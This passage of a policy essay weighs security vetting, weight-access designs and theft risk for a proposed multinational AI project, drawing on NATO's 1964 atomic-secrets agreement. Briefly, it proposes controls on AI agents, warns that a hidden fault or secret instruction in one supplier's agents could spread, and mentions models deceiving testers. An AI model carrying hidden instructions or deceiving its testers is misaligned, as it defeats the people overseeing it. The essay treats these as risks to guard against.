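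Two other rules in the 1964 agreement would suit unreleased models and versions without safeguards. Members need American approval to copy documents classified SECRET or above, except in an emergency, when they must notify the United States as quickly as possible. The United States may decide which categories of people can see the information.

The agreement would be a poor template for a partnership of equals. It requires NATO members to let the United States use, without charge and for defence purposes, any invention that results from the information. That may be fair when one country supplies nearly everything, but states that had paid for a shared AI model would probably not accept it. They could let a group of members, instead of the largest contributor, approve copies.

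### Who would need vetting?

A shared project could keep NATO's exemption for ministers if it gave them no technical access to the weights. Ministers would need to know what a model can do and what decisions it requires, but they wouldn't need a password to the machines that hold it. The 1964 agreement is stricter because it limits access to people with clearances and lists no exemption for ministers.

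Ministers could still leak what they heard on the governing board, as the Hungarian foreign minister did after EU meetings. Under the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, each state would nominate a representative to the board, and a large majority would have to approve the choice. NATO and the EU give members no say over one another's ministers. The rule would help only if members could later withdraw their approval, and they might use that power to exclude someone for political reasons.

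Vetting company staff would matter more than it does in NATO because some plans, such as MacAskill's, would hire one or more companies to develop the models. Their governments would have to sponsor clearances for staff who could access the model weights, including senior executives. Other staff could work under ordinary employment checks and tight limits on access.

Contractors need the same treatment as staff with the same access. The 1964 agreement requires every contract and subcontract involving atomic information to bind the firm to the agreement's security rules. A shared project should also not let a vendor be the only body that checks its own workers, which was the weakness in Anthropic's arrangement with its contractors.

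The project could assess dual nationals individually, as NATO members do. NATO sets stricter conditions for citizens of non-NATO countries who serve in a member's armed forces or government. The member must be willing to share similar secrets of its own with the person's country. It must also investigate the person as thoroughly as it would a NATO national, and be able to punish them for a leak. People who meet these conditions still cannot see atomic information.

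For an AI project, the condition about the person's country would exclude almost every Chinese citizen, however long they had lived abroad. A more sensible rule would drop that condition and keep the other two, because hiring a researcher is not the same as sharing secrets with the researcher's government. If investigators could not check someone's early life in a hostile country, the project could offer that person work that does not involve the newest weights.

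AI agents have no equivalent in NATO's rules. Repeated testing could replace a background investigation, with new tests whenever the model, its tools or its instructions changed. Each agent should have its own identity, a named person responsible for it, and no more access than its task requires. It should not be able to grant access to another agent or count as the second person under a two-person rule. Members would also need to agree on whose agents to use. If one country's company supplied them all, a hidden fault or secret instruction could affect every part of the project.

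### Three ways to share a model

Members could each hold a copy of the weights, use a model that runs at one site, or ask a small cleared staff to run it for them. This choice probably affects security more than the vetting rules do.

| Design | NATO failures it would prevent | Risks that remain | Dependence on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member holds a copy | None | One corrupt official or disloyal government can give away the model, and a suspended member keeps its copy | Little, until members want the next model |
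| Members use a model at one site | Officials like Simm copying files in their own country; slow or informal exclusion of a distrusted government | Theft at the site; members misusing the model or copying its abilities | The host can cut off or degrade the service, or read members' requests |
| A small cleared staff runs it for all | The same, and most misuse by members' officials | A spy on the staff; leaks from the governing board | Members rely on the host and must also show the staff their questions |

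Separate copies of the model give members the most independence, but they also recreate the problem NATO had at its founding, when every ally that received a secret could leak it. This design makes sense only for models that would do little harm if stolen.

A single site lets the project cut off a member within minutes, but it also lets the host do so. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all users, according to The Jerusalem Post. G7 leaders then discussed giving access to selected "trusted partners". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the export controls on 30 June. Allies had not caused the interruption and had no vote on when it would end.

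*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding this dependence by building a project without the United States or China. It warns that a country supplying AI to others could also copy those countries' sensitive data or withhold its best models. It advises members to minimise their use of computers in non-member states or under foreign ownership. This would protect the members from Washington, but they would still depend on whichever member hosted the computers.

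A treaty could reduce a host's power by requiring a second site in another country and advance notice of any restriction. MacAskill also wants the leaders of every founding member to have access to kill switches, so that the United States could not simply take over the data centres. But if any one founder could use the switch alone, a hostile or careless government could stop the whole project. Requiring two or three founders to act together would reduce that risk but slow the response to a real takeover.

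Uppsala University (2026) reports that distributed training, which uses chips in several places to train one model, is reducing the need for one enormous data centre. That would make it easier for European states to contribute. But each site may have to hold some or all of the model's weights during training, so every additional site needs the same protection.

Having a small cleared staff operate the models would suit the most dangerous ones, such as those that could help design weapons. Members could send in a problem and receive an answer the staff had checked. This would be too slow for everyday use by thousands of officials, and some governments would refuse to reveal their intelligence questions to a foreign staff. A project could reserve this design for a few models and let members use the rest over a network. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly propose that a project publish the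 weights of low-risk models, license riskier ones to selected companies, and run the most dangerous itself.

### Fewer people or better people?

Suppose ten members each hold a copy of the model's weights, and 60 people in each country have access, for a total of 600 people. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45 percent.

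| People with access | Yearly risk per person | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.1% | 45% | Over 99% |
| 600 | 0.05% | 26% | 95% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 6% | 45% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 3% | 26% |

Halving each person's risk through better vetting reduces the yearly chance to about 26 percent. Moving to a single site with 60 people reduces it to about 6 percent with no change in vetting. For 600 people to reach the same level, vetting would have to cut each person's risk to a tenth, and no method has been shown to do that. The number of people with access is also easier to check than the effect of vetting, which a project can only guess.

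These rates are invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so there is no good record for estimating them. Limiting access to even 60 people may be hard because, according to the Google DeepMind paper, building a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to the weights.

The risks would also be correlated. A foreign service might recruit several people from one team, or a corrupt vetting officer might clear a whole group of spies. A government that wanted the weights could order all 60 of its people to help. If the average risk per person stays the same, such links make thefts cluster, so the chance of at least one theft is lower than the table suggests. But the same links weaken controls that rely on a second person. The chance that two colleagues are both thieves in a given year is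 one in a million if their risks are independent, but it could be close to the chance for one person alone if the same service recruited one through the other.

The table also leaves out outside hackers and AI agents. Limiting access to sixty people at one site would do little to protect the files if a flaw in the site's network let anyone copy them.

### Objections to vetting

Strict vetting could exclude the people a project most needs. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Many have lived in several countries, so their backgrounds take a long time to check. Some would also refuse the lifestyle monitoring and limits on later employment that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, especially when private companies offer good pay without these conditions.

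A project can reduce this problem by fully vetting only the people who can copy the weights or change the controls on them, but it can't eliminate it, because some of the best engineers need that access to train the model. MacAskill expects that an international project could recruit top researchers and persuade them to accept burdensome security more easily than a purely American one. That is plausible for people who worry about one country controlling AGI, but nobody has tested it.

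Vetting may also spread the strongest state's standards, as it did when Britain adopted positive vetting to get American atomic information. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could decide most ordinary questions with its 52 percent of the votes. The plan does not list clearance standards among the major decisions, so the United States might be able to set them alone. It could then exclude a critic or a rival company's staff on security grounds. Adding clearance standards to the list would prevent this, as would letting a panel from several countries hear appeals.

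Leaving out the strongest state is another answer, but it would leave the project with far less computing power. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100s, a common AI chip, compared with 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. A project that needs American chips will probably have to accept some American rules. Its other members have the most bargaining power before they commit their money and researchers.

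The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. A project could classify evidence that its model was unsafe and threaten to prosecute anyone who disclosed it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising safety research could slow it, because a variety of independent groups would probably progress faster. Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a mistake that everyone inside the project had made.

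Petropoulos and colleagues propose protection for whistleblowers, public safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do, even during training. They also propose internal audits that managers could not influence and that would be partly public. A project could adopt these measures and still keep its weights secret, since a report that a model deceived its testers does not help anyone copy the model. Some findings, such as a working method for making a weapon, would have to stay secret. The project could give cleared outside experts the right to report those findings directly to every member government, without permission from the host or the project's director.
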